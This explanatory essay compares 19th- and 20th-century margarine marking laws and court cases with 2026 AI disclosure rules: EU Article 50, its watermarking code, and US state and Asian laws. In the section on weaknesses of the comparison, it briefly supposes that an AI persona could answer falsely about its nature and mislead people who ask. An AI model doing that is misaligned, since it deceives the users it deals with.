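# What the history of imitation-product labelling laws teaches about mandatory AI disclosure

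## Why were imitation products made to carry a mark?

Labelling laws for imitation products require makers or sellers of a substitute to tell buyers what it is. Here, an imitation product is any product made to look or work like a better-known one, whether or not the buyer knows it is an imitation. American states began passing marking laws for margarine, the standard example, in the 1870s, and *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter* (Dupré, 2009) calls it the first domestic food that the United States federal government regulated. Legislatures have recently applied the same approach to artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, EU rules have required companies to label AI-made content that looks authentic (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). A growing number of American states require companies to tell consumers that a chatbot is not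 a person (DLA Piper, 2026, *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise*). There are about 150 years of evidence on whether such marks can work, much of it about edible fats such as margarine.

### A cheap fat that passed for butter

In the 1860s France was short of butter, and Napoleon III offered a prize for a cheap substitute for the navy and the poor. The chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès patented one in 1869, though MNopedia's *Minnesota's Margarine Battles, 1885–1975* dates the process to 1867. He extracted the softer fat from beef suet and agitated it with water and milk solids until it thickened like churned cream. The French never took to his "oleomargarine", but Dutch butter merchants and Americans did. The first American factory seems to have opened in New York City in 1873, according to Wiest's *The Butter Industry in the United States* (1916). *I Can't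 Believe It's Pink Margarine*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode based on interviews with food historians, reports that New York State was producing over 20 million pounds a year by 1882.

Undyed margarine is white. Butter from grass-fed cows is yellow because grass contains carotene, and the British patent application for Mège-Mouriès's process already listed yellow colouring among the ingredients. Dyed margarine looked like butter and tasted much like it. Dairy producers called this fraud, but *The Butter Wars* (Rupp, 2014) points out that butter makers routinely dyed their own product when corn-fed cows gave pale milk fat. Buyers took yellow as a sign of good milk, though it was never a reliable one.

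Margarine's promoters marketed it as the equal of butter, and in many cases as genuine butter, according to New York Almanack's *Crimes Against Butter* (2022). It is much harder to say how often customers were cheated. Hansard records that in March 1884 a member of the British Parliament cited a press account of a New York Senate inquiry, which said that two-thirds of thirty butter samples had only a remote connection with milk. The same account said that the makers used acids strong enough to rot a workman's boots, which makes the figure harder to trust. 99% Invisible describes an inspector who found a shop selling a suspicious product at the price of butter and needed a chemist to prove what it was, but says the extent of the fraud is unclear.

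### What the seller knew and the buyer did not

A grocer knew what was in the tub because he had bought it as margarine, but his customer could not tell by looking and often could not tell by tasting. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and grocers could profit from it. In Minneapolis and St. Paul in 1916, according to MNopedia, high-grade margarine averaged 26 cents a pound and high-grade butter 40 cents. At those prices, a grocer who sold margarine as butter gained an extra 14 cents a pound, more than half the price of the margarine.

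A grocer who sold yellow margarine as butter probably made the full fourteen cents a pound only if he also evaded the federal tax. From 1902 that tax was ten cents a pound on coloured margarine and a quarter of a cent on uncoloured. Minnesota law had in effect banned yellow margarine by 1916, so the 26 cents was presumably the price of uncoloured margarine. If so, a grocer who paid the tax on yellow margarine and sold it as butter would have made a little over four cents a pound.

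Sellers could charge very different prices for the same product when buyers could not judge what it was. In 1884 a witness told a New York Senate committee, in testimony that Wiest quotes, that some retailers sold oleomargarine at twenty cents a pound and others at thirty, while still others sold "butterine" (a trade name for much the same thing) at thirty, thirty-five and even forty-five cents, all out of the same tub.

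Customers overpaid, and honest margarine sellers lost trade to dishonest ones. Butter makers lost sales and saw their prices fall. Only the butter makers were organised. Wiest, who thought most laws express some group's economic motive, credits dairy farmers with starting the movement for margarine laws and says they easily enlisted consumers, who were being defrauded daily. Protecting buyers and protecting butter makers were different aims, though at first the same statute served both, and the history of these laws is hard to understand without distinguishing them.

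Several states banned margarine, including Minnesota in 1885, but New York began with a law in 1877 that required it to be marked. The argument for marking margarine instead of banning it was that, by most expert accounts, very little was wrong with the product itself. Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist of the US Department of Agriculture, held that the objections concerned fraud and deception more than nutrition. If deception is the only harm, an accurate label removes it, and poor households can still buy a cheap fat. A New York court gave this principle a legal basis in *People v. Simpson Crawford Co*. It held that the state may require a seller to offer margarine as what it is and on its own merits, and that the seller has no right to the extra value that an artificial resemblance to butter adds.

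AI-made content creates a similar gap. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that when pictures are unlabelled, people tend to attribute the ones they like to human artists, whatever the real source. Respondents most often said they had looked for technical errors such as malformed hands, but those who did showed the same tendency as strongly as everyone else. This was a hard test of that strategy because the researchers had removed obvious defects from the AI-made pictures. The study did not record purchases, so it has no figure comparable to the 14 cents.

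### The kinds of required mark

A required mark is any sign that a seller or maker must legally attach to a thing so that others can tell what it is. These marks differ in where they are placed and who can read them.

A *wrapper label* sits on the packaging or beside the content, and can be separated from the product or content it describes. New Hampshire once required sellers to offer margarine in tubs or boxes marked "Adulterated Butter" or "Oleomargarine" in plain Roman letters at least half an inch high. Forty sellers in the city of Manchester deceived their customers anyway, according to Manchester Ink Link's *Crimes against humanity, circa 1899*. The nearest equivalent for AI is an icon or caption next to a picture. A *bot disclosure*, a statement that a person is dealing with a machine, is also a wrapper label when it appears at the start of a conversation.

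A *built-in mark* is one that people can perceive in the product itself. The notorious example is the pink dye that a few states required in margarine. A minority of the House agriculture committee proposed a gentler version in the reports that the U.S. Congress printed in *The Oleomargarine Bill* (1901). Manufacturers would press the word "oleomargarine" in sunken letters into every one- or two-pound block, under a printed wrapper. A grocer could throw away the wrapper, but he would have had to rework the block to remove the letters.

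A *hidden tracer* is a mark that only a test or a machine can detect. The EU's AI Act requires firms that develop generative systems to include one, in the form of a machine-readable marking that makes their output detectable. One option is a watermark, a signal embedded in the content that people do not notice. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), a legal analysis of the EU rules, argues that this kind of marking and a visible label serve different purposes, since technical information about origin does not settle whether a picture misleads anyone.

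A *mark of origin* shows where a product came from, and producers of the genuine article often use it to distinguish their goods from substitutes. *Spreadable Fats*, guidance from Ireland's food safety authority (FSAI), explains that EU law allows a seller to add the word "traditional" to "butter" only if the product comes directly from milk or cream. A dairy wants to display that word, whereas a fraudulent margarine seller wants to remove the label that identifies his product as a substitute. Provenance metadata, data attached to a file that records how someone made and edited it, can help a photographer distinguish their work in the same way.

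*Passing off* is the legal wrong of presenting one's goods or services as another trader's. Normally the injured trader sues after a misrepresentation, and there is no general duty to disclose anything in advance. In its classic form, the law also protects the reputation of a particular business, and no single dairy owned the word "butter". A grocer who sold yellow margarine as butter might therefore cheat every customer without pretending to be any identifiable competitor. Marking laws covered this case. They also applied to sellers who said nothing and let customers assume from the colour that the margarine was butter.

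### Three tests for a mark

The success of a marking law depends on whether authorities can enforce it, whether the mark is hard to evade, and whether it informs people. A law can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Enforcement requires the state to find and punish violators at a cost it will bear. The Senate agriculture committee concluded in 1901 that some of the largest margarine manufacturers guaranteed their retailers protection against prosecution under state law. If they did, fines were no deterrent. The committee was recommending a bill that the dairy industry wanted, so its account of the manufacturers may be biased.

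People can evade a mark unlawfully by removing it, or lawfully, as manufacturers did in the 1910s when they sold white margarine with a packet of dye for the customer to knead in. The House minority, who opposed the bill, thought the only just complaint against the existing federal law was that a retailer could easily take margarine out of its marked package and hand it over in a plain wrapper. Evasion can also make a mark counterproductive. *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, from the American free-speech group FIRE, argues that bad actors will get round AI labels and that their unlabelled fakes will then look more genuine, since people will assume that AI-made content carries a label. The plain wrapper may have worked in much the same way, since buyers who expected margarine to be stamped could take an unstamped product for butter.

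A mark informs only if the person who ends up with the product sees it, understands it and comes away with a more accurate belief. In the U.S. Congress volume, the Senate committee judged that the federal law of 1886 identified margarine to wholesalers but was of little value to consumers, who were often served it unwrapped in restaurants. Even a mark that reaches consumers may go unread. Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, warns that people who see "AI" labels everywhere will stop noticing them, though this is a forecast and not a measurement.

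A mark could do well on all three counts and still be bad law. Minnesota required margarine to be coloured pink, which distinguished it from butter but also stopped people from buying it.

### Earlier comparisons of butter and AI

The best-known attempt to connect these histories is Calestous Juma's book *Innovation and Its Enemies*, which covers 600 years of disputes over new technology, from coffee to AI. Juma used the older cases to put the debate about AI in context, according to the Harvard Belfer Center's page on the book, *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). In the World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?* (2016), he writes that resistance grows when people expect the benefits to go to a few and the risks to fall on many, and that the balance of power in society decides what happens next. *Book Review* (2016), from the free-market blog Technology Liberation Front,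 describes the margarine chapter as a catalogue of rules that the dairy industry won against a cheaper rival, and calls those rules anti-consumer.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, wrote his doctoral dissertation on artificial butter. His *What artificial butter tells us about Artificial Intelligence* compares the two. Both, he argues, rely on poorly paid labour in the global South, are almost indistinguishable from the original, and attract users who find the real thing too expensive or too far away. A century ago, entrepreneurs even sold machines that were supposed to detect artificial butter but didn't. He thinks the political response differs, because governments then took harsh measures against artificial butter, and France practically banned its sale from 1897.

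His contrast looks weaker now that AI labels are compulsory across the EU, though a label is much less restrictive than a near-ban. Juma uses the margarine laws to illustrate what incumbents can get from legislators, while Kayser-Bril's account suggests that governments can restrain a substitute when they choose to. Both explain why governments acted. The three tests are meant to address a separate question, whether people learned anything from the marks.

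TIME has examined a related comparison, between proposed "AI Nutrition Facts" labels and the nutrition panel on food packaging. That panel lists what is in a food shoppers can already identify, while the margarine mark served the more basic purpose of identifying the food.

### Where the comparison is weak

Margarine was a physical good that passed through a limited number of hands. Federal law charged its manufacturers $600 a year, its wholesalers $480 and its retailers $48, so officials had at least a list of licence holders to visit, and every fraudulent pound needed its own fat and its own freight. Anyone can copy a picture or a recording at no cost. A person who strips the label once has stripped it from every copy made afterwards. (Copying also reproduces a mark inside the content, for as long as nobody edits it out, so this difference does not count only against marking.)

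AI content is also often speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that when an American government compels a company to publish information about its products, it regulates that company's speech. Courts have usually been most lenient towards plain factual disclosures in commerce, and the outcome is less certain where a disclosure has no close tie to economic activity. The article covers laws about training data and safety reports, but the same reasoning applies to labels on AI content. A label on a satirical video that somebody posts for free may fall outside commerce, unlike a label on a tub for sale.

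Much AI-generated content is never sold, which makes it harder to regulate than margarine. Because margarine was cheaper than butter, dishonest sellers could profit by passing it off as butter, but Congress could reduce that profit with a tax. A fabricated recording of a politician has no retail price, and its maker may want votes or attention, which can't be taxed.

Finally, an AI persona, meaning a name, character, voice or face through which an AI system deals with people, differs from margarine in that it can answer questions about itself. The law can require the company behind the persona to make those answers true. Inspection is then easier, because an official only has to ask the persona instead of sending a sample to a chemist. But a persona can also answer falsely and mislead people who were suspicious enough to ask.

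## What must AI systems and AI-made content disclose today?

The disclosure laws in force in December 2026 fall into two groups. Laws on AI personas require companies to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Laws on outputs require marks on pictures, recordings, videos and sometimes text, which people may encounter outside the system that made them. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers both. The United States has no federal counterpart, so its rules come from the states, especially California.

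EU law splits disclosure duties between *providers*, which develop AI systems and supply them under their own names, and *deployers*, which use them professionally. The company behind a video generator is a provider, and an advertising agency that makes a commercial with it is a deployer. Somebody who makes a fake video at home for fun is neither and has no duty under Article 50 to label it, but the generator's provider must still mark the file.

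### Telling people they are dealing with a machine

Paragraph 1 of Article 50 covers any AI system meant to interact directly with people, including chatbots, voice assistants and agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user). The provider must design the system so that it tells users they are dealing with AI. The law firm Paul Weiss (2026) notes that the duty applies to AI systems, not to the models they run on. A start-up that builds a counselling chatbot on another company's model must therefore comply itself.

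The Commission explained how it interprets these duties in guidelines adopted on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before most of the duties took effect. The guidelines are not binding, but a company that ignores them can expect to have to explain why. Under the guidelines, a provider cannot rely on a disclosure hidden in its terms and conditions or on a vague line such as "this system uses LLMs". An AI agent must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, whereas margarine labels told buyers only what the product was. Providers need not tell users that they are dealing with AI where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed user, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly.

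Unlike the other paragraphs, paragraph 3 does not concern things that could be mistaken for something else. Deployers of systems that recognise emotions, or that sort people into categories from their bodies or faces, must tell the people exposed to such a system that it is in use. They can do so in writing, aloud or with a standard icon, but must do so no later than the first exposure. Giving notice does not make the use lawful, and the AI Act bans some of these systems.

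Under paragraph 5, the information required by every duty in the article must be clear and distinguishable, and must reach people by their first interaction or exposure. For a chatbot, that means the start of the conversation. For a podcast or a long video, one notice at the beginning may not be enough under the guidelines, since some of the audience will miss it. The two remaining paragraphs of the article leave other transparency duties intact and require the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to encourage codes of practice.

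A breach of Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For firms just above the EU's small-business size, the ceiling is whichever is lower, according to the law firm Cobalt (2026). *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, explains that the 7% ceiling some Chinese-language coverage mistakenly gave for unmarked content belongs to a new ban, in effect since 2 December, on AI-made intimate images of people who have not consented.

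California's first bot law is much narrower than Article 50. Since July 2019, SB 1001 has made it unlawful to use a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, but only where the aim is to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot is not liable. The statute has no penalty of its own, so enforcers rely on general consumer law. Because SB 1001 requires intent to mislead, it works more like a fraud statute than a labelling law, whereas Article 50 applies whether or not a chatbot is used to deceive.

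SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, drops the test of intent for companion chatbots. The statutory definition, which the law firm O'Melveny quotes, covers systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must tell users clearly that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person could take it for a human. Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Signs Bill Imposing Rules on Chatbots* (2025) reports that operators must give additional notices to users they know are minors. The statute requires one at least every three hours, with a reminder to take a break.

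People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right has drawn attention because the claims could be large. From 2027, operators must also file annual reports on crisis referrals and their suicide and self-harm protocols, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*.

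California added to this law in September 2026 with SB 1119, or "Adam's Law". *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only American statute that makes companion-chatbot operators assess the risks to child users and submit to independent child safety audits. It also requires age verification and default limits on how long a child can chat. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a child who suffers actual harm can sue, or a parent can sue for them. The legislature had already required companies to tell children that the companion was a machine, and it evidently did not think that was enough, since very little of the new law concerns disclosure.

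SB 243 exempts chatbots used only for customer service, but another new law, AB 1609, covers some of them. It requires businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue to disclose when a customer is dealing with a chatbot. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check In*, these businesses must also let customers ask for a human during business hours, and must try in good faith to connect them within 15 minutes or book an appointment within one business day. For customers the chatbot can't help, access to a human is probably more useful than the disclosure.

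Other states require companies to make disclosures in different circumstances. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* (2026) lists Utah, Colorado and Maine alongside California as states that have passed or amended chatbot disclosure rules.

Utah's general rule, as amended in 2025, requires a business that uses generative AI with a consumer to disclose it if the consumer clearly asks. This rule is weak because people who don't suspect they are dealing with a machine won't ask. Members of licensed occupations must disclose without being asked in high-risk exchanges, such as those that involve personal medical or financial advice. Fines are up to $2,500 per violation.

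Maine's 2025 law bars anyone from using a chatbot in trade in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the consumer gets a clear and conspicuous notice. A breach counts as an unfair trade practice. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that, for adults as well as children. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

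Colorado's AI law is less settled. The state passed a broad AI law, SB 24-205, in 2024, but *AI Regulatory Roundup* (VanDruff, Schneider and Cahill, 2026) reported in May 2026 that enforcement was on hold while legislators worked on an overhaul. A separate law on companion bots, now called the Chatbot Safety Act, restricts claims that a bot is a health care provider, dietitian or attorney. The attorney general proposed rules relating to it on 11 August, according to *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tech Policy Press).

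The number of such laws depends on what one counts. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists eleven states with laws on consumer chatbots as of June 2026, including Georgia, Iowa and Washington but not Utah or Maine. Some of the eleven laws are not yet in effect. Nebraska's and Idaho's both start on 1 July 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

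### Hidden tracers in AI-made content

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect it as AI-made or AI-altered. The mark acts as a hidden tracer, and the provider's technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing, such as spell-checkers, are exempt.

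An amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 50 applied. It gave generative systems already on the market another four months to comply with paragraph 2, which requires them to mark their output. Systems launched from 2 August had to comply immediately, so for a while a small firm's new product had to mark its output when the best-known generators did not. The grace period ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Content already in circulation before August needs no mark, though according to Cobalt the Commission recommends adding one where feasible.

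Nobody has yet settled what a compliant mark looks like. 凤凰网科技 reported on 2 December that common EU technical standards for marking, and the detailed rules for making detectors work together, were still unfinished. The Commission has not identified any single technique that satisfies the Act. For now, the most specific guidance is the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026.

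A provider who signs the code must use at least two machine-readable techniques together, usually provenance metadata with a digital signature that reveals tampering, and an invisible watermark in the content itself. Somebody who strips the metadata must still remove the watermark, which serves the same purpose as the sunken letters proposed for margarine in 1901. The provider's terms of service must also forbid users to strip metadata, though this may do little to stop a determined forger.

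Text is harder to mark. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so the code requires only one marking technique. Text shorter than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 150 words, needs no watermark. Under the code, this threshold is expected to fall as the technology improves, but until then many social media comments and product reviews will be too short to need a watermark. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had explained how it would mark text written by its model Claude, and that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

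People need a detector to make use of a hidden tracer, and the code goes further than the wording of paragraph 2 by requiring signatories to offer a way to check content for their marks, in principle free of charge. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for high-volume requests if the service costs them a lot to run, but regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups must always have free access. Signatories don't have to identify content whose marks somebody has removed, because the available tools are not good enough.

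A person with a suspicious picture may also not know which detector to try, and would have to run it through Google's tool, then OpenAI's, then every other provider's. By 2 February 2027 providers must make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that one query is enough. The code suggests several ways to do this, including a shared detection service and a readable pointer in the file to the right detector.

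### Labels that people can see

Paragraph 4 makes the deployer responsible for the visible label. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make or alter a deepfake, meaning realistic but artificial images, audio or video, must disclose that the content is AI-made or AI-altered. An evidently artistic or satirical work still needs a disclosure, but only one that does not spoil the work. The duty also applies to AI-made text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The guidelines set strict conditions for that exception, which a quick sign-off or a spell-check does not meet.

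A hidden watermark does not count as a label. A newspaper that publishes a synthetic video cannot rely on the generator's watermark, because the duties to watermark and to label fall on different parties. The publisher's lack of harmful intent is not a defence either, since the test for a deepfake is objective.

Deployers may use a common EU icon, which comes in three variants. One marks content that is entirely AI-generated, and another marks content that AI has modified. The third is a basic icon with an interactive second layer where viewers can find out more. The European Commission's Q&A page on the code, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, describes the icon as optional. Deployers who don't use it must still meet the labelling duty, but they can do so with other words or another design.

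Under the code, people must be able to recognise the label at once, without clicking on anything, and it must stay visible for long enough. Where possible, the deployer should embed it in the content. Embedding matters more than the icon's design, because a caption beside a video is a wrapper label, which disappears when somebody downloads the clip and posts it elsewhere. An icon within the frames is a built-in mark, and a forger has to crop or repaint the video to remove it. For audio, the code requires a spoken disclaimer.

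### Who has signed the EU code

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. By 18 November, the European Commission's (2026) list of signatories had grown to 266. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking and 219 the section on labels, so 56 had signed both. Signatories of the marking section include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Those of the labelling section are more varied and include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania, the European Court of Auditors and several Greek news sites.

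The November list does not include xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs or Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator. A company can lawfully stay out of the code and satisfy Article 50 another way, but it then has to show the authorities that its own measures are adequate. Paul Weiss expects such a company to face closer scrutiny and more requests for information. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have assessed the code as adequate. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) presents adherence as a simple and legally certain way to demonstrate compliance.

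### California's hidden disclosures

California's AI Transparency Act has had three versions. The legislature passed the first, SB 942, in 2024. In 2025, AB 853 postponed the act's start from January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for online platforms and camera makers. On 30 September 2026, less than two months after the act began to apply, SB 1000 rewrote the rules for providers with immediate effect.

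The original version of the act covered only generative systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. A provider had three main tasks: to embed a "latent" disclosure (a hidden tracer) in images, video and audio, to offer users the option of adding a "manifest" disclosure (a visible label), and to supply a free tool that could detect content made by its own system. The act has never covered text.

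SB 1000 removed the threshold, so the act now covers any generative system open to the public in California, however small. It also removed the visible-label option. A reason given in the bill's findings, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, is that conflicting visible and hidden information about where content came from damages trust in both the content and the people shown in it. The option had offered limited protection against deception, because users chose whether to add the label and anyone who wanted to deceive people would have left it off.

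The hidden disclosure is now more informative. It must state, directly or through a link to a permanent website, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created the content or altered it. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with. The whole duty applies only as far as technically feasible, and minor changes such as cropping or resizing don't trigger it. Every provider must still give users a free tool for checking content, although Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that providers may now direct users to a qualifying third party's tool instead of building their own.

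Other companies often run a provider's system under licence, and some may switch off the marking. If a provider learns that an identifiable licensee has done this, it must end the licence or send a formal notice within 72 hours. On receiving a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If the licensee does neither, or fails to report back, the provider must tell the state's attorney general. Providers have no duty to look for such cases.

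A Californian who looks at an AI-made picture today may see no sign that AI made it. That should begin to change on 1 January 2027, when the California Business and Professions Code's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), as amended by AB 853, will start to apply to large online platforms. These are social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines that had more than two million unique monthly users in the past year. They will have to check the content they distribute for provenance data in a widely adopted format, such as Content Credentials, the main one. They will also have to show users whether such data exists and which AI system or camera made the content, and let them inspect the details. They may not knowingly strip the data out.

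This makes the platform like a grocer who has to show customers the stamp on the tub. The visible disclosure therefore depends on the hidden one still being intact when the content reaches the platform.

The platform duties have also changed since 2025. AB 2713 revises how platforms must detect and display provenance data, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks among the measures Governor Newsom signed on 30 September, apparently as part of AB 2713.

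From January 2027, the act also bars websites that host AI systems for download from knowingly offering one that fails to place the required disclosures. From 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must by default embed a hidden mark of origin in what new devices capture, disclosing the maker's name, the device and the time. This second duty applies only where it is technically feasible and fits established standards.

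The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a provider that broke one rule for a year would owe about $1.8 million. That would matter little to a large AI company, but it could bankrupt a small developer of the kind that SB 1000 has just brought within the act. The steepest penalty, $50,000 a day, applies to a provider that falsely presents its system as assistive technology for disabled people, which is exempt until 2029. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, but private individuals cannot (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

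The European and Californian rules on hidden tracers are similar by design. In Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the experts who chaired the EU code's working group on marking say the Californian act was instrumental in shaping their own rules. The two differ on visible labels, since the EU requires professional users to label their deepfakes, while California's act places no requirements on people who publish them.

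Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose conspicuously when they knowingly use a "synthetic performer", an AI-made figure that viewers would take for a human but that resembles no identifiable person. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 1050, in August, and it was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September. Tobey and colleagues note that the bill also covers audio-only advertisements, which New York's law does not.

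### Federal attempts to override the states

Companies would prefer one set of rules to fifty, and the Trump administration has sided with them. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported that the administration and leading Republicans wanted a pause on state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a proposal that Congress override them.

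An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In August 2026, Morgan Lewis still described federal efforts on AI content transparency as being at an early stage. At the end of September, while Newsom was deciding on the last of the year's bills, AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed an approach that, according to WilmerHale, favours industry self-regulation over government oversight. Newsom still signed SB 1000. In practice, companies that operate nationally tend to follow the rules of the strictest large state, at least until Congress or a court intervenes.

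### Rules in Asia

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to add a label that people can see or hear to content that might confuse or mislead the public, and to write a hidden label into the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when they find one. The measures also forbid anyone from maliciously deleting, altering or forging the labels.

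South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative AI, label its output as AI-made, and make realistic fakes clearly recognisable. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year.

India relies on platform liability. Its rules, amended in February 2026, require prominent labels and permanent metadata on synthetic audio and visual content. Large social media companies must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and take steps to check the answer. A platform that fails to comply risks losing its legal immunity for what users post, which could be far more damaging than a Korean fine. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, resembles Article 50 in requiring providers to add machine-readable marks and deployers to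 put visible labels on realistic fakes.

### The main rules by kind of mark

The table lists the main disclosure duties under European and American laws. None of these laws requires the equivalent of dyeing margarine pink, such as giving every chatbot a robotic voice.

| Kind of mark | Rule | Who must act | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot disclosure | EU, Article 50(1) | Provider | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
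| Bot disclosure | California, SB 243 | Companion-chatbot operator | 1 January 2026 | Private suits: actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Bot disclosure | New York, companion law | Companion-chatbot operator | November 2025 | $15,000 a day |
| Bot disclosure, on request in most cases | Utah | Business using generative AI | 2024, amended 2025 | $2,500 per violation |
| Wrapper label, or built-in mark if inside the content | EU, Article 50(4) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | As for Article 50(1) |
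| Wrapper label, or built-in mark if inside the content | New York, synthetic performers | Advertiser | June 2026 | $1,000, then $5,000 per violation |
| Wrapper label drawn from provenance data | California, AI Transparency Act | Large online platform | 1 January 2027 | $5,000 a day |
| Hidden tracer | EU, Article 50(2) | Provider | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | As for Article 50(1) |
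| Hidden tracer | California, AI Transparency Act | Provider | 2 August 2026, rewritten 30 September 2026 | $5,000 a day |
| Mark of origin | California, AI Transparency Act | Maker of cameras, phones and recorders | 1 January 2028 | $5,000 a day |

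## What counts as an imitation, and what counts as AI-made?

A marking law applies only to products that fit its definition, so sellers have a reason to make products that fall just outside it. For American margarine, the definition that mattered most came from the tax law of 1902. Congress did not require margarine to be white, but it taxed coloured margarine at ten cents, forty times the rate on uncoloured, so whiteness nearly became a built-in mark. The lower rate applied only to margarine "free from artificial coloration that causes it to look like butter", and manufacturers and tax collectors disputed the meaning of "artificial" for nearly thirty years.

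An earlier draft had denied the lower rate to margarine with any "coloration or ingredient" that made it look like butter. Judge Hough, interpreting the act in 1928, went back to the Senate committee debate, where critics had objected that this wording would exclude every naturally yellow ingredient, even butter, and leave no margarine eligible for the lower rate. Congress therefore removed "ingredient" and added "artificial". This left the lower rate open to naturally yellow margarine, and manufacturers soon tried to qualify for it that way.

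### Dyed butter and palm oil

In *McCray v. United States* (1904), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a fifty-pound package of yellow margarine that a retailer, McCray, had bought with tax stamps at the lower rate. Butter made up more than a third of the recipe, and a commercial dye in that butter made the margarine yellow. The statute allowed butter as an ingredient and defined it as butter whether dyed or not, so McCray concluded that the lower rate applied. The Court called this an "obvious non sequitur". Its test was whether the finished margarine contained artificial colouring, however the colouring had got there. Margarine coloured with naturally yellow spring butter still qualified for the lower rate.

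McCray also attacked the tax itself, arguing that ten cents a pound would destroy the trade in coloured margarine and that Congress was using the tax to regulate a business the Constitution left to the states. He also called it arbitrary to tax dyed margarine when butter makers dyed nearly everything they made outside the spring. The Court rejected these arguments. It held that Congress had the power to levy excise taxes, and that judges could not strike down a lawful tax because it was too high or because they suspected the motive. If Congress abused the power, it was up to voters to correct it. The Court also thought the two products different enough to tax differently, since people could mistake dyed margarine for butter.

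Senator Miller opened the debate on the original tax in 1886 by saying openly that he wanted control of the industry and not a large increase in revenue, as quoted in the Senate Committee on Finance's *Repealing the Taxes on Oleomargarine* (1949). Dewees (1939), in *State and Federal Legislation and Decisions Relating to Oleomargarine*, a survey for the Department of Agriculture, credits *McCray* and a 1919 ruling on a drug tax with opening the way to later laws that favoured one industry over its competitor. Congress could now penalise a product's appearance without showing that the appearance had deceived anybody, although the Court set a limit in 1922 when it struck down a tax on child labour whose regulatory purpose was plain on its face.

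The margarine in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cliff v. United States* (1904) contained just under 1% palm oil, which is naturally a strong yellow. Cliff's lawyers argued that the statute listed vegetable oil as an ingredient, that even a little palm oil replaced the same amount of another permitted oil, and that the tax commissioner had no power to prescribe recipes. The Court looked at the ingredient's function and held that a substance that did substantially nothing except colour the margarine was artificial colouring, even if it was on the statute's list. Anyone who claimed the lower tax rate also had to prove that the product qualified for it.

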